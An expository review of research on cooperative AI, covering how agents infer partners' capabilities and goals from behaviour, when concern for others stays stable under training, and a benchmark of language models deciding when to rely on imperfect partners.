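# Training agents to model and value what other agents can do, and when such concern for others is stable

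## What it means for an agent to model others, care about them and be exploited

Some researchers propose training artificial agents to estimate what the agents around them can do, and to treat those agents' ability to act as worth protecting or increasing. For example, a household robot might tidy a flat with a new human partner who, over several evenings, never lifts the heavy box. The partner may have a bad back, prefer lighter jobs, or have noticed that the robot always moves the box in the end. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) start from a similar case in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They point out that such behaviour may reflect a deliberate strategy or an inability, and that the best division of the work depends on which. The robot must also decide whether to help when helping leaves it worse off, and it cannot settle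 that by watching its partner.

Evolutionary game theory, the oldest of the fields behind this work, studies which behaviours spread in a population and which die out. John Maynard Smith and George Price set out its central idea in *Nature* in 1973. Research on empowerment, a measure of how far an agent can affect its environment, began with Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, and later researchers applied the measure to helping a second agent. Machine theory of mind dates from *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and Song, 2018), which trained a neural network to predict other agents from their behaviour alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named cooperative AI and set out its programme, calling for a field devoted to helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

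### Agents, policies and games played over time

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed. Its reward is a number that scores each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's aim as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that adjust a policy towards that aim.

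With two or more agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. At each step, every agent picks an action and receives its own reward. The current state and all the actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. In the flat, the state consists of the positions of the box, the plates, the robot and the person. The agents' rewards may coincide, as when both partners score for a tidy flat, or be exactly opposed, so that one side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Most situations of interest lie somewhere in between. Murphy notes that, unlike in single-agent training, each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it shifts when they change their policies, as they often do.

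Reward also differs from material payoff, which is what the agent gains or loses, such as battery charge, time or money. A designer can reward the robot whenever the human benefits, which changes what the robot does but does not recharge its battery.

### Goals, capability and reliability

A partner's goals are what it is trying to bring about, its capability is what it can bring about, and its reliability is how often it succeeds when it attempts something it can do. For example, one partner may want a box moved but be unable to lift it, while another may lift it easily but drop it one time in five.

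Rabinowitz and colleagues describe theory of mind as covering desires, beliefs and intentions. Dafoe and colleagues add capabilities to what an agent needs to understand about others, and Tisnikar and colleagues model only capabilities. They represent a person as a list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether the person can pick up a plate, and use twenty entries in their simulated household. If the person attempts an action without a capability it requires, the state of the world does not change. Because the list describes the person rather than the task, a robot that learns its partner cannot lift heavy things can use that knowledge in a different task. Tisnikar and colleagues argue that most preferences machines learn from behaviour are instead tied to the task in which they were learned.

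To infer capability from behaviour, Tisnikar and colleagues assume that both partners share a goal and that the robot knows the reward function, including preferences. These assumptions almost entirely rule out unwillingness as an explanation when a partner doesn't act. Without them, a success is much clearer evidence than a failure to act. One successful lift shows that the partner can lift the box, but a bad back and a settled dislike of lifting would explain a hundred evenings without a lift equally well.

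A yes-or-no list also cannot represent a partner who sometimes drops the box. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests how language models rely on imperfect partners, using scenarios in which contributions can fail and the failure rate can vary between tasks or change over time. In one scenario, a software update alters a partner's performance on a single type of job, so results on another type provide no information about the change. Chu and Huang also observe that success under guidance is limited evidence of what a partner can do alone. They separate all such estimates from the decision to rely on a partner, and note that psychologists have long distinguished how able, benevolent and honest a partner seems from the willingness to depend on that partner.

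The three explanations call for different help from the robot. A partner who cannot lift the box needs the robot to take it every time. A partner who lifts it unreliably may only need the robot to help lift it. A partner who does not want it moved needs no help, and a robot that moves it anyway has misjudged the partner's goal. If the partner could lift the box and would like it moved, but prefers that someone else make the effort, the robot's problem is no longer one of estimating the partner's abilities and goals.

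### Helping for a return and helping for the other's sake

Dafoe and colleagues take each agent's basic preferences as given and use "cooperation" to mean that agents find ways to improve their joint welfare. Two entirely selfish traders can cooperate in this sense, and cooperative AI does not require them to become less selfish.

Behaviour is other-regarding when it gives weight to another agent's interests or options beyond their usefulness to oneself. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses the related term "altruistic" for behaviour that aims to benefit others, sometimes at a cost to the actor. In one of its simulated rooms, a helper agent can hold a door open by standing on a switch, but only the other agent can collect the apple behind the door. The researchers score the helper only by what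 the other agent obtains. The helper does not know the other agent's goal, so they train it to widen the range of states the other can reach, reasoning that having more options helps with most goals.

While favours flow both ways, a self-interested reciprocator and a caring agent may look identical. Once the favours are no longer returned, only the caring agent keeps giving. An observer faces a version of the robot's original difficulty, having to infer from behaviour alone why an agent gives.

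### The giving game

The smallest setting that contains the problem is a game between two agents, A and B. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pay a cost c = 1 to hand the other a benefit b = 3. These are the material payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B gives | B does not give |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A does not give** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B gives, A earns 2 by giving and 3 by not giving. If B does not give, A earns −1 by giving and 0 by not giving. Either way, A is better off by 1, the cost of the gift, if it does not give, and the same holds for B. Not giving is therefore the best reply to whatever the other does in a single round, and two agents who both reason this way earn 0 each instead of the 2 each they would have earned by giving.

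This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Dafoe and colleagues give the payoffs as 1, −0.5, 1.5 and 0, which are half the numbers above.

A policy is exploitable to the extent that others can take benefits from it without return and leave its holder worse off than if it had not helped. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds on average and neither side knows which round is the last. Against a partner that never gives, an agent that always gives loses 10 on average and the partner gains 30. An agent that plays tit-for-tat, giving in the first round and then copying the other side's previous move, loses only 1 against the same partner. It is still worse off than if it had never helped, but it is less exploitable because its loss does not grow with the length of the game, as the always-giver's does. Similarly, *Learning Robust Social Strategies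 with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative.

That definition depends heavily on the word "evidence". To the recipient, a gift that was lost on the way looks the same as one that was never sent. An agent that withdraws help after every missing favour will withdraw it from a partner who couldn't help because of a bad back, as well as from a freeloader. Mistakes about capability and reliability therefore lead to mistakes about whom to stop helping.

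(Murphy uses "exploitability" in a narrower, technical way. In a two-player zero-sum game it measures how much, averaged over the two players, each could take from the other by playing a best reply. The giving game is not zero-sum, because every gift creates 2 more units than it destroys, and an agent there can lose out by refusing to help as well as by helping.)

An agent can guard too strictly against exploitation. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) requires an agent to be both consistent and compatible. A consistent agent learns to play a best reply to any fixed partner. A compatible agent, when paired with its own kind, reaches an outcome that no available alternative improves for both. One of the paper's measures of consistency is regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned from some other fixed action if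 the partner's moves had stayed the same. In the giving game, every gift then counts as a regret of 1, even between two tit-for-tat players who are each earning 2 a round, because the calculation ignores that the partner would have stopped giving. Loftin and colleagues also look for good joint outcomes only among the equilibria of the single round, and the giving game has just one, in which nobody gives, so an agent that met their standard in this game would hardly ever help anyone.

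### Three senses of "stable"

Researchers who call a behaviour stable may have any of three tests in mind.

The usual test of stability in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, in which no single agent can gain by switching its policy while the others keep theirs. In one round of the giving game, the only equilibrium is for both players to refuse. Dafoe and colleagues note that repetition changes this because a future gift can depend on a present one. If the game lasts ten rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 20 each, while one that switched to never giving would get 3 in the first round and nothing after it.

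A trait is evolutionarily stable in a population if a small group with a different trait cannot displace it. Residents must do better against residents than the newcomers do, or else tie with them there and do better against newcomers than the newcomers do against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* warns that several competing definitions are in circulation, and the choice between them matters for tit-for-tat. A few always-givers who enter a tit-for-tat population earn the same as everyone else, because nobody ever refuses to give. The two strategies tie on both comparisons, so tit-for-tat fails the strict definition, though it passes a weaker one that accepts the second tie. Because always-givers earn as much as the residents, they can become common by chance. With the numbers above, once they pass about 63 percent of the population, a rare agent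 that never gives earns more than the 20 that the residents earn, and it spreads. So tit-for-tat can pass the equilibrium test and still be open to exploiters once enough always-givers have joined the population.

The remaining test is stability under training, meaning that further training does not wear the behaviour away. This matters in practice for language models, because they acquire cooperative habits in earlier training and their developers then train them further. Piche and colleagues trained several openly available models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent pursued its own reward and treated the other as part of the environment. They used three two-player games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and its moves relabelled A and B, because the models had probably read about the original. In all three games, average rewards settled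 at the level that greedy play produces. The repeated dilemma has cooperative equilibria, but that did not guarantee that this kind of training would find one or stay there. It is less clear that training destroyed an equilibrium, since a model with cooperative habits may have started closer to always cooperating, which is not an equilibrium, than to tit-for-tat.

Mutual refusal in the single round passes all three tests, so a stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. The opposite mismatch matters more for agents that care about others. Suppose a designer sets A's reward to A's own payoff plus half of B's. A gift now changes A's reward by −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, whatever B does, so A's generosity is stable under training, and more training makes A give more dependably. Piche and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which every agent's reward is the sum of everyone's. A still loses 1 in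 material payoff in every round against a partner that never gives, but training doesn't correct this because A's reward from each such round is positive. If the people who run such agents keep and copy the ones with the best material results, A's type will become less common even though its training worked as its designer intended.

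## Inferring what another agent can do

To help a partner who cannot lift a heavy box, a robot needs to estimate what the partner can lift, often from the partner's behaviour alone. Researchers have mostly tried two ways of doing this. Some train a neural network on many agents until it predicts new ones well, and let it learn what makes agents differ. Others list the possible capabilities in advance and search for the combination that best explains what the partner did.

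### Learning to predict unfamiliar agents

In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network of this kind, called ToMnet. Its input is the movements of agents in mazes of 11 by 11 squares, which contain a few objects the agents can consume. One part of the network condenses an agent's past episodes into an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarizes that agent. Another part condenses the current episode into a second list, and the last part uses both lists to predict what the agent will do next. The network uses the same trained weights for every agent, so the weights capture what is typical of the training population. They act as a prior, the belief an observer holds before seeing the individual, and the embedding adjusts that belief as evidence comes in.

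In the simplest test, each agent moved at random with its own fixed tendencies, so the researchers could calculate the best possible prediction, and ToMnet came close to it. ToMnet also predicted the kind of agent it had trained on better than other kinds, so such a network may be less accurate when it is trained on one population and used on another.

The experiment closest to inferring capability used three kinds of agent, which the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see a five-by-five window of squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on 120 new ones. Given five past episodes of a new agent and no label for its kind, it predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall and then turn, that sighted agents without memory would take whatever object was nearby, and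 that agents with memory would explore. In effect, it inferred what an agent could perceive and remember from how the agent moved.

An inability can hide an agent's preferences, and an observer can't infer a capability that doesn't affect behaviour. ToMnet's embeddings of blind agents held no information about which object the agent preferred, because an agent that can't see the objects never shows a preference among them. ToMnet could also hardly tell agents with a seven-square window from agents with a nine-square one, because the difference rarely changed what they did.

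Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version of the Sally–Anne test, in which a child has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. ToMnet always observed the whole maze, including the object's move, but it correctly predicted that an agent too far away to see the move would head back to the old place. Its predictions matched the limits of the agents' field of view only approximately.

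Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a trained agent can model other agents using only its own observations and actions. During training, the model learned to reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions from the agent's own. In some cases, the agent then earned about as much reward as one with full access to the others' behaviour. However, its training partners followed only ten fixed policies per environment, and a new human partner won't follow any of these.

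### Working with strangers

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working with an unfamiliar partner without agreeing on anything beforehand. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests whether language models can do this, traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken (2005) and the formal definition to Stone and colleagues (2010). According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), most work since then has varied the partner's style of play but kept partners otherwise alike. If every partner in training can do everything, a robot gains nothing from learning to recognize what a partner can't do.

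In *Improving Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Modeling* (2020), Kwiatkowski added a component to an agent's network solely to estimate its partner's skill level, and found that the pair coordinated better in a small grid world where both shared the reward. A single skill level can't represent a partner that washes plates well but can't lift boxes. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) still lists quickly inferring a new teammate's capabilities, reliability and intent as an unsolved problem, and notes that an existing method for inferring capabilities assumes the designer already knows which classes of capability exist.

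### Testing lists of capabilities against behaviour

The method of Tisnikar and colleagues, Capability Estimation via Contextual Models (CE-CM), also starts from a list that the designer supplies. In their simulated flat, the twenty yes-or-no entries record whether the partner can enter, pick up, put down and wash in each of five rooms. The robot does not know the entries and estimates them as follows:

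1. The robot and its partner finish a task, and the robot records the sequence of states the flat went through.
2. The robot draws 500 candidate lists at random. In the flat, each entry has an 80 percent chance of being "can".
3. For each candidate, a planner works out the best joint plan for the same task with a partner limited in that way.
4. The robot compares the states in that plan with the states it recorded, and keeps the candidate if the two are close enough.
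5. It adds the surviving candidates to those from earlier tasks. If more than half of them say that the partner can do something, the robot assumes so.
6. It makes a joint plan for the next task with this estimate, carries out only its own part, and starts again.

Simulating behaviour and keeping the lists that fit the observations is called approximate Bayesian computation. It replaces an exact calculation that would be far too slow, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observed behaviour under every possible list. Twenty entries allow more than a million lists, and each has its own planning problem.

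The comparison works because the robot knows the penalty for each action. Handling a plate carries a penalty of 1 for the partner and 4 for the robot, so the best plan gives the plates to any partner who can handle them. If the robot ends up with the plates, it rules out the candidates in which the partner could have taken them, because they fit the partner's behavior poorly. The penalty for handling the blanket is the same for both, so a partner who leaves the blanket reveals much less about what they can do.

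The method worked very well in the flat. Tisnikar and colleagues tested it with one partner who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, and another who could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. After five tasks, the robot's estimates of what each partner could do were almost entirely right. A robot that assumed its partner could do everything never learned otherwise, and one that assumed its partner could do only what it had seen the partner do learned more slowly. The simulated partner could overrule the robot when their plans clashed. It overruled about 75 percent of actions at first, but this fell below 5 percent for the more limited partner and below 30 percent for the other. Some of the remaining clashes were only about the order of the work.

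Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes, was harder. It involved ten capabilities and three simulated partners: one couldn't handle vegetables, one couldn't cut or deliver, and one couldn't handle plates or deliver. After five tasks, 18 to 20 percent of the capability entries were still wrong. The robot assigned its partner far fewer impossible actions, but two of the three partners overruled it about as often as before. This is because there are many equally good ways to make a salad, and the robot can't tell from a list of capabilities which one its partner has in mind.

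### Why people do not match the plan

Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 15 rounds each, 225 rounds in all. In each round, the game blocked certain actions and told the player which ones, so the researchers knew the true list. They ran the inference on the recordings afterwards.

CE-CM mostly failed. It typically kept fewer than ten of its 500 candidates per task, and it often could not update its estimate at all. For example, if a player fetches a plate before chopping the tomato, but the planner would chop first, the player's sequence of states matches none of the simulated plans, so the robot rejects the correct candidate along with the wrong ones.

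The paper's remedy, CE-CM-Div, generates up to 50 different plans for each candidate and keeps the candidate if any plan comes close to what the person did. It kept between 120 and 175 candidates after five tasks, and its errors were much smaller. The table gives the share of wrong entries. For comparison, it also gives the share for a crude guess that the player can do everything, which can be worked out from the list of capabilities.

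| What the player could not do | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div | Guess: "can do everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20, or 0.40 if both knives are off limits |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

On human players, CE-CM-Div clearly beats CE-CM but does hardly better than making no inference. Part of the reason may be that a more capable partner can behave in more ways, so a candidate with many capabilities is more likely to have one plan among fifty that fits. Tisnikar and colleagues found that a moderate amount of variety among the plans worked best. Their result is good evidence that people's behavior shouldn't be judged against a single optimal plan, but weak evidence that a robot can yet infer a person's capabilities from a few rounds of play.

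### The heavy box, with numbers

The partner in the flat leaves the heavy box for the robot three evenings in a row. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that a partner who can lift it would still leave it on 30 percent of evenings, and that one who cannot lift it always leaves it. The robot starts at even odds. After n evenings on which the partner leaves the box, its belief that the partner is able should be

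0.3ⁿ / (0.3ⁿ + 1),

which is 23 percent after one evening, 8 percent after two and 2.6 percent after three.

Neither version of CE-CM would give these figures. If the best plan for an able partner has the partner carrying the box, CE-CM drops "able" after one evening. CE-CM-Div keeps "able" as long as one of its sampled plans has the robot carrying the box, so it would stay at even odds however many evenings passed. Both methods test only whether a hypothesis can produce the behaviour, not how often it would, so neither uses the 30 percent.

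The problem is worse if the robot also considers a third hypothesis, that the partner is able to lift the box but unwilling. Suppose an unwilling partner always leaves the box too. If the robot starts with a third of its belief on each hypothesis, then after three evenings "able and willing" has fallen to 1.3 percent and the other two have risen to 49.3 percent each. Those two will always stay equal because they predict the same behavior. The robot's belief that the partner can lift the box, willing or not, has fallen from 67 percent to just under 51, and further evenings will never take it below 50. Without the third hypothesis, the robot would by now be 97 percent sure that the partner was unable to lift the box.

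That error benefits the partner. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) connects inability to the old principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. A robot that follows this principle takes over the box for good, and the partner only had to leave it alone for three evenings. In the giving game, a partner excused as unable to give gets 3 every round while giving nothing, whereas two givers would get 2 each. Feigning inability therefore exploits specifically those agents that make allowances for it.

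People sometimes manage what others infer about their competence by making a task harder for themselves. *A signaling theory of self-handicapping* (Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg, 2026) studied this using a game show in which a contestant answered 20 questions and needed 8 right answers to pass, but could choose beforehand to have only a random 10 of the answers count. Across two experiments with 400 people, participants chose this handicap more often for very weak and very strong contestants than for those who were just good enough to pass. Judges who did not know that contestants had a choice thought better of those who failed with the handicap than of those who failed without it. This benefit shrank when judges knew about the choice.

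CE-CM puts the robot in the position of the uninformed judge. It attributes the partner's behaviour to capabilities and shared preferences, and ignores the possibility that the partner is acting to influence what the robot infers. Xiang and colleagues model the better-informed judge as starting from a different prior, because the choice of a handicap is itself evidence. A robot could similarly raise its prior for "unwilling" whenever the partner would benefit from help. This would make the robot harder to fool, but also more suspicious of partners who really are unable, such as those with bad backs. Seeing the same behaviour on three more evenings still wouldn't show whether a partner was unwilling or unable.

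### What would separate "cannot" from "will not"

The robot needs a situation in which an unable partner and an unwilling one would act differently. The obvious way to create one is to change the reward. In the first of three experiments in *Collaborative Decision Making Is Grounded in Representations of Other People's Competence* (Xiang, Vélez and Gershman, 2023), participants watched cartoon contestants try to lift a heavy box. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)* (Zimmerman, 2025) describes the design in detail. Each contestant tried alone for $10, then alone for $20, then with another contestant for $20 each. Participants knew that a contestant of average strength could lift the box with full effort, and a very strong one with half effort. After each round, they judged how strong the contestants were and, when someone succeeded, how hard that person had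 tried.

A contestant who fails for $10 and succeeds for $20 was probably holding back. Failing both times suggests weakness, though $20 may still be too little to motivate the contestant. The researchers' model, in which effort depends on both competence and reward, captured people's judgments across the three experiments. CE-CM has no term for effort. ToMnet came closer to accounting for it in an experiment where a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every step. The network predicted that an agent that made a long detour for an orange object would go for orange anywhere, and that an agent that took the nearest object would do so again. Distance served the same purpose as the $10 and $20, because walking past closer objects shows that the effort of walking doesn't decide the agent's choice.

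Unlike the cartoon contestants, the partner in the flat has a reason to hide their strength. Suppose, again for illustration, that lifting the box takes the partner 1 unit of effort, and that once the robot knows the partner can lift it, the partner will have to do so on ten more evenings. Lifting it tonight then means 11 units of effort in all, so a partner who is feigning weakness will refuse any one-off reward worth less than that. If the partner refused a reward of 10, the robot would wrongly take this as strong evidence of a bad back.

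Inability is harder to fake across different tasks, and the design of CE-CM helps here because its estimates carry over from task to task. A partner who can't lift the box shouldn't be able to lift a suitcase of the same weight either. Someone who feigns a bad back has to keep up the pretense with the suitcase, even when it is their own and they need it at the station. Someone who just dislikes tidying will leave light things lying around too. Each new task is another chance to distinguish inability from unwillingness, provided that the tasks differ in what the partner stands to gain, not just in the objects involved.

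The robot could also run a test by leaving the box where it is for a week. If the partner moves it, the robot learns that the partner can. If the box stays put, the partner may be unable to lift it or may be waiting for the robot to do it, and a partner that was honest about needing help will have gone a week without it. Deciding whether to run the test despite that risk is part of deciding whether to rely on a partner at all.

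### Where the assumptions give way

Besides the shared goal and the known reward function, CE-CM assumes a partner who knows what both of them can do, and who overrules the robot whenever the robot's action conflicts with the partner's own plan. It also assumes that the partner's capabilities stay the same over the tasks, that the robot sees the full state of the world, and that the same actions in the same state always have the same result. (The assumption about constant capabilities seems the least important. When the researchers changed a simulated partner's capabilities after five tasks, the error came back down to about 0.1.)

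When agents' interests diverge, the first assumption to fail is that they share a goal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* separates the goals that reward an agent from those that reward its teammates, and identifies which of them a single agent can reach alone. An idle teammate in this setting may want something else, and a robot that assumes a shared goal will mistake this for inability. The assumption that the robot knows the reward function also fails, because the robot knows what a tidy flat is worth to the team but not what an evening on the sofa is worth to its partner.

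The partner's right to overrule the robot becomes a problem when the partner has interests of their own. In the simulations, this right keeps the robot's evidence reliable, because the observed behaviour always follows the plan of the partner, who knows the true capabilities. But a partner who would rather not carry the box can overrule the robot and hand it the box, and the robot will count this as evidence that the partner can't carry it.

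The inference also fails if the agent makes only the weaker assumption that everyone is rational, instead of assuming a shared goal. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) considers partners who each have private payoffs, learn sensibly from experience, and reach good joint outcomes with others from their own population. It proves that knowing only this is not enough for a newcomer to cooperate reliably with such partners. The newcomer also needs recordings of how members of the population treat one another. With those, it can imitate an ordinary member until it has worked out its partner's type, and then commit to a strategy that suits that type.

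An agent can do its task this way without answering the question about the box. In Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' example, an inexperienced surgeon does best in slow, cautious operations, and a colleague only has to learn that and slow down. The payoffs are the same whether the surgeon can't go faster or prefers not to, so the surgeon's type doesn't distinguish the two. That may be enough for planning an operation, but an agent that excuses others only when they are unable to do something, not when they are unwilling, needs to know which is true.

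The assumption that actions always have the same result can fail even when partners want exactly the same thing, because one of them may be unreliable. CE-CM also uses the sequence of states, not the partner's actions, so it cannot distinguish a partner who strains at the box and gives up from one who never went near it. Recording attempts would help with honest partners, but dishonest ones would have to feign inability more convincingly.

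## Deciding when to rely on another agent

Suppose the partner in the flat is willing to carry boxes but drops one in five, and that carrying a box itself counts as a loss of 3 units for the robot. Dropping a box of books does 2 units of damage, so the average loss from handing over the books is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Dropping a box of china does 20 units of damage, so the average loss from handing over the china is 4. The robot should therefore hand over the books and carry the china itself, even though its estimate of the partner is the same for both. It could also check the partner's grip first, or take one end of the box. Each option has its own loss, and each affects what the robot will know, or what the partner will be able to do, next time.

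### Adding up the later costs

Because of these later effects, comparing tonight's costs is not enough. Chu and Huang score each action by its expected cost-to-go, which is the cost of the action now plus the average cost of everything that follows, assuming the agent makes its later choices as well as possible:

Q\*ₜ(h, a) = E[cₜ | h, a] + Σₒ P(o | h, a) · V\*ₜ₊₁(h, a, o)

V\*ₜ(h) = the smallest Q\*ₜ(h, a) over all available actions a

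Here h is the history so far (the rules, past actions and feedback), cₜ is the cost at step t, and o is a possible observation after the action. V\* is the cost-to-go of the best action, which is zero after the last decision, so the calculation runs backwards from the end.

In their example with the software update, a partner faces a small job of type X, a job of type Y, and a large job of type X. For each type, there is a 70 percent chance that the partner is good, succeeding 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The agent can delegate a job for free and see the result, or buy a backup that guarantees success but reveals nothing about the partner. Failures cost 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, and backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, there is a 40 percent chance that the update resets the partner's ability on X, making it equally likely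 to be good or weak.

If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises to 0.875, and the possible update lowers this to 0.725. Delegating the last job then costs 3.18 on average, which is less than the 3.5 for the backup, so the agent should delegate. If the partner fails the first job, delegating the last one costs 5.88 on average, so the agent should buy the backup. If the agent bought a backup for the first job, it has no evidence about the partner, and delegating the last job would cost 3.94 on average, so it should buy the backup again.

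Delegating the first job brings the total cost of all three jobs to 6.63, compared with 7.54 for buying the backup. Of the 0.91 difference, 0.68 is saved on the first job. The other 0.23 is the value of information, which is the reduction in later costs from being able to adapt later decisions to what one has seen. The result of the Y job has no such value, because it should not change the decision about the last job.

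### How seven models decided

Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in 23 categories of joint work, including conflicting advice, plan review, alarms and teaching. Each scenario has three decisions. The researchers worked out the best action at each point in every branch, including after an earlier mistake. They gave seven language models the rules, probabilities and costs, but no tools, and ran each scenario once per model.

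| Model | All three decisions optimal | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Chose to learn through work (of 15) | Helped the wrong contribution (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 | 10 |
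| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 | 2 |

The scores of Qwen and DeepSeek partly reflect formatting, because an answer that the scoring program could not read ended the scenario and counted as an error. This must have happened in at least 49 of Qwen's 141 failed scenarios and at least 41 of DeepSeek's 72, given the number of decisions these models never reached.

In most of the other errors, the models did notice the evidence. In a separate test, Chu and Huang showed the models 36 pairs of histories and asked for one decision after each history. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their choice in all 31 pairs where the best action differed between the two histories and kept it in all five where the best action stayed the same, but they did not always choose the best action. In one pair, the agent chooses a contract for a partner whose work has just passed or failed a quality check. The ordinary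 contract is best after a pass, and a more expensive one that rewards performance is best after a fail. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a still more protective guaranteed contract after a fail. They were right to choose more protection after a fail, but they bought too much both times.

### Tests that do not pay for themselves

In 74 scenarios, the agent can test one of two contributions before work starts, knowing that one of them may later be replaced. Testing is worthwhile in 42 scenarios and a waste in the other 32.

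In one of the 32, a team at an archive can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The expected total cost is 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it, including the fee. The test saves an expected 0.046 in later costs, so buying it leaves the team 0.254 worse off on average. Every model except Sol bought it. Gemini's test came back positive and its later choices were all optimal, so anyone judging only by the outcome would have missed the mistake.

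The seven models ran 108 unnecessary tests in total, 107 of them on the contribution that would not be replaced. Testing that contribution makes some sense because the result stays relevant for longer. But 61 of the 108 tests could not have lowered later costs even if they had been free, because they could make the agent surer about its partner but could not improve its decisions. Models also skipped useful tests. Of the 42 scenarios where testing was worthwhile, Haiku skipped it in 8 and Qwen in 5.

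The same calculation applies when the robot considers leaving the heavy box for a week to see whether its partner lifts it. The test is worthless if the robot would carry the box afterwards whatever happened. If seeing the partner lift the box would make the robot stop carrying it, the test may be worth a week of clutter, depending on how likely the partner is to lift it and how many boxes are still to come.

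### What each way of relying reveals

An agent has to delegate a task to see whether its partner can do it. If the robot always carries the china itself, it will never find out that its partner has become more careful, so its estimate of the partner will stay low.

It can therefore make sense to accept a higher cost now for a more informative division of work. Chu and Huang found 15 scenarios in which the best first action has a higher immediate cost but produces feedback that improves later decisions. In one, two advisers each propose a route. Reserving both routes has an average cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only that at least one route worked, while an agent that relies on one adviser learns whether that adviser was right. Over three rounds, the total cost is 9.282 if the agent starts by reserving both routes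 and 8.681 if it starts by relying on one adviser. Sonnet and Haiku both reserved the two routes.

Sonnet was willing to buy information when it was labelled as such. Seven of the 15 scenarios have a counterpart in which the agent can buy an explicit audit instead of choosing an informative division of work. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but never chose the informative division in the originals. How often an agent checks its partner is therefore a poor measure of how well it learns about that partner.

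Assistance can change the partner's ability as well as what the agent observes. In an assembly task, an agent can help, at a cost of 0.6, with either timing, which goes right 69 percent of the time, or the fit between parts, which goes right 55 percent of the time. Help raises the chance of good timing by about 16 points and of a good fit by about 22. Helping with timing still leads to a lower total cost (12.39, against 14.31 for fit) because the later work depends more on timing. Sonnet made the understandable mistake of helping with fit, which would have been the better choice if the job only needed both things to go right and they were independent (a 53 percent chance of success against 47).

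### When the exact odds are known

Some of these errors could come from miscalculating the probabilities of the partner's possible states rather than from deciding badly given those probabilities. To test this, Chu and Huang reran 24 specialized scenarios and gave the models the exact probability of each possible state at every step. Across the 396 decisions that had the same history and readable answers in both runs, the seven models together corrected 18 errors and made 10 new ones. Haiku corrected six errors and made five new ones. Sol, which had made no errors on these scenarios in the first run, made one in the rerun.

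Qwen seemed to gain the most, going from 12 fully optimal scenarios to 20. But only two of its eight improved decisions replaced a readable wrong answer; the other six replaced answers that the program could not read. The experiment is small, and most decisions were already right without the help, but it suggests that a better estimate of a partner's reliability is not enough to produce good decisions about when to rely on that partner.

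### Profiles drawn up in advance

Developers can also test a partner once and reuse the result across many decisions. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) builds a profile of each model from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between two models' answers to the same prompt. Gu sorts the prompts into 30 types by meaning and records how often each model wins on each type. A new request goes to the model with the highest win rate for its type. If votes on that type often end in ties, the system takes precautions, such as asking the user a clarifying question or having the second-best model audit the answer.

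The evidence for these profiles is thin. Knowing the prompt type raised the accuracy of predicting the vote from 54.1 to 54.8 percent, and the predictor also used information about the two answers, which isn't available when deciding whom to ask. A tie may also mean that both answers were good, in which case an auditor adds nothing. The rule also ignores how much harm a mistake would do, so it would treat a box of books and a box of china alike if ties were equally common for both.

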